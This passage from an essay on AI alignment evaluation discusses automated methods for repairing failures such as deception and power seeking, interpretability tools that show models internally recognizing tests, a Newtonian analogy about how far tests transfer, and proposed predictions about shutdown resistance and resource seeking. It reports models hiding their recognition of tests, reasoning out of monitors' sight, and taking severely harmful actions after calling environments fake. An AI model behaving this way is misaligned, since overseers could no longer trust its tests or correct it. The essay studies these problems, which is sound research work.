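It is easier to test whether a repair found on small models works on large ones than whether good behaviour survives a real chance to take over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to requests designed to get around safeguards.

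For each failure, five agents proposed methods, trained the small model for about 30 minutes per attempt and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers withheld a further benchmark from the agents and rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-back benchmark. Selected methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and helped in nearly all of the longer test conversations. Training against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over. This fits the point about blind spots, because a method that must satisfy several different tests has fewer ways to exploit a flaw in one of them.

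Chen and colleagues also tried a case closer to the one developers will face. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the comparison probably makes its result look better than it is.

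In these experiments, the method carried over to larger models. The researchers applied it again to each one and measured the result, which they could do because failure was harmless. They did not train a small model, make it much more powerful and check whether it stayed safe. The increase in size, a factor of 4.7, was also modest, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks. Their approach needs a target benchmark, so it cannot yet deal with failures that are unknown or too rare to measure. Still, a reliable way to repair each new model would be valuable as long as developers can see what needs repair.

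### Reading a model's internal activity

Behavioural tests share a weakness if a model can recognize them. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might have a different weakness. Hubinger points out that a more capable model will be better at acting well in a test, but not necessarily at keeping its recognition of the test out of its internal activity.

One recent tool translates that activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of internal activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. If the rebuilt pattern is close to the original, the description probably carries information about it. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal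 activity represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. AI agents with the tool were also better than agents without it at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that its descriptions are true. Anthropic applied the tool to the Mythos 5 incident. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote that its environment was simulated, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. This could mean the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's descriptions sometimes contain fabrications, and Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence.

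Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason Lindsey gives is that reading what models write may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

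Tools that examine a model's internals already help people investigate incidents and monitor models in use, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer can count them as a second kind of test, one that probably misses different problems than behavioural tests do. Nobody has yet measured how different, and the case for releasing a superintelligence could not yet rest on these tools.

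### The interstellar delivery

In Yudkowsky and Soares's thought experiment, physicists who know only Newton's mechanics have to get an interstellar delivery right the first time. The example shows how a theory can pass any number of partial tests and still fail. The table compares the energy needed to reach various speeds with the energy Newton's formula gives.

| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Energy needed, compared with Newton's formula |
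| --- | --- |
| 0.01% (about the Earth's speed around the Sun) | Less than one part in 100 million more |
| 1% | 0.0075% more |
| 10% | 0.8% more |
| 50% | 24% more |
| 90% | 3.2 times as much |

At the speeds of planets and cannonballs, the theory passes every test the physicists can run. A thousand more tests at those speeds would add almost nothing, because none of them can show whether the theory holds near light speed. If the physicists then launched a craft with the energy that Newton's formula gives for 90 percent of light speed, it would reach only about 70 percent of light speed, and the trip would take nearly 30 percent longer than predicted.

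One could reply that the physicists did have a warning. Astronomers noticed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the nineteenth century, even though it is less than one part in ten million of the angle the planet travels. If physicists could find such a small anomaly in their best theory yet, AI researchers might also notice early signs of trouble.

An anomaly alone, however, does not show whether a theory is wrong. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune there. Newton's theory did not need to change. Le Verrier later suggested another unseen planet to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but there was no such planet, and this time Newton's theory was wrong. A regulator who stopped a launch for every anomaly would have been wrong about Uranus and right about Mercury. In the online supplement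 to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a realistic regulator could recognize that it had to refuse. This is part of why they want people to stop building superintelligent systems and do not trust an international body to decide when it is safe.

An anomaly that grows as tests approach the conditions of the decisive case deserves more concern than one that shrinks. The unexplained turning of planets' orbits is largest for Mercury, which moves fastest and feels the Sun's gravity most strongly, and much smaller for Venus and the Earth. In AI, the evidence is mixed. Newer models are better at recognizing tests and at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and both trends weaken the tests. But on Anthropic's scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, average scores were between about 4.5 and 6 for most older models and below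 2 for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

People also have to act on a warning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one without some of the training tasks meant to teach the model to respect limits. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned. Its earlier reports had also described milder forms of the behaviour seen in the incidents.

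Physicists could also get around the delivery problem by accelerating something harmless to the dangerous speed. In 1901 Walter Kaufmann found that very fast electrons from radium behaved as though their mass grew with speed, which showed on a laboratory bench that Newton's mechanics failed there. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that AI has no equivalent of the electron, because the condition that matters is a system's real ability to win, and nobody can make that harmless. Carlsmith's proposal to study similar changes on safe inputs is the nearest substitute. I find the electron comparison the most useful way to think about the example, because it turns a general worry about transfer into a search for harmless systems that are already in the unfamiliar range in some respect, such as models with superhuman skill in one field or real authority over something unimportant.

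### Predictions that agent foundations could register

Physicists trusted general relativity before LIGO because it had made risky predictions that came true. Defenders of claims from agent foundations could build a similar record for those claims by writing down in advance what they expect future models to do.

Hubinger has come close to this. At the start of 2024 he estimated how likely each of three sources of misalignment was to become a catastrophic problem. He gave 5 to 10 percent to misalignment that arises merely from training ever larger models to predict text, and has since lowered this to between 1 and 5 percent because scaling has not produced it. He gave 10 to 15 percent to training that accidentally brings out a bad character the model has learned to imitate. Models have since shown this problem, but only in easily detected forms. He gave the highest figure, 20 to 25 percent,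 to training on tasks that involve influencing the world over a long time, such as running a company. In late 2025 he thought there had been too little such training to test the idea.

These forecasts are more open to revision than most, but nobody can score them because "catastrophic problem" is not tied to a specific observation or date. Hubinger decided for himself how far each probability should move. A comparable list from agent foundations itself is also hard to find. The table suggests what such a list might contain.

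| Claim | Prediction about coming models | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent with a long-range goal avoids shutdown because shutdown blocks the goal | Models trained on longer tasks interfere with shutdown more often, mainly when nobody else would finish the task | Interference does not rise with task length, or is as common when another copy will take over |
| Almost any long-range goal makes resources useful | Models trained to run a simulated business for months also collect access they don't need in unrelated jobs | The habit stays within business tasks |
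| An agent protects its goals from change | Test models with a long-range goal behave better when they expect retraining to follow bad behaviour | They behave the same either way, although they can tell the situations apart |
| A misaligned agent waits for a real chance | In staged opportunities, harmful acts become more common as a model rates the opportunity more real and more likely to succeed | Harmful acts are unrelated to those ratings, or most common when the model calls the situation fake |

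The results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are weak evidence against the last prediction, since those models took severely harmful actions only after calling the environment fake. The evidence is weak because Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 showed that a model's statements about its situation can be unreliable, and because nobody had registered the prediction beforehand.

The details in the table matter because other theories also predict some of this behaviour. A model might resist shutdown because it has read stories in which AIs do so. A model pursuing a goal that someone else can complete has a reason to stop resisting when another copy will finish the work, but imitation gives no particular reason to stop. Researchers could test this difference by varying only whether another copy will finish the work.

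A registered prediction also needs a named measure, a threshold, a date and a probability, and a rival should give a probability for the same event. Suppose a defender gives one of these predictions 80 percent and a critic gives it 30 percent. The odds shift towards the defender's theory by a factor of about 2.7 if the prediction comes true, and towards the critic's by a factor of 3.5 if it fails. Four independent successes at these probabilities would shift the odds by a factor of about 50, enough to raise a theory's odds from 1:10 to 5:1.

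Those odds would apply to the theory's account of systems that cannot yet win. Applying them to a superintelligence would still require assuming that what holds for those systems also holds for it. Failed predictions would be informative too, provided the theory's defenders had said in advance how capable a model must be, and how long its tasks must last, for the prediction to apply. Otherwise they could answer every failure by saying that the model was still too weak or its training too short.
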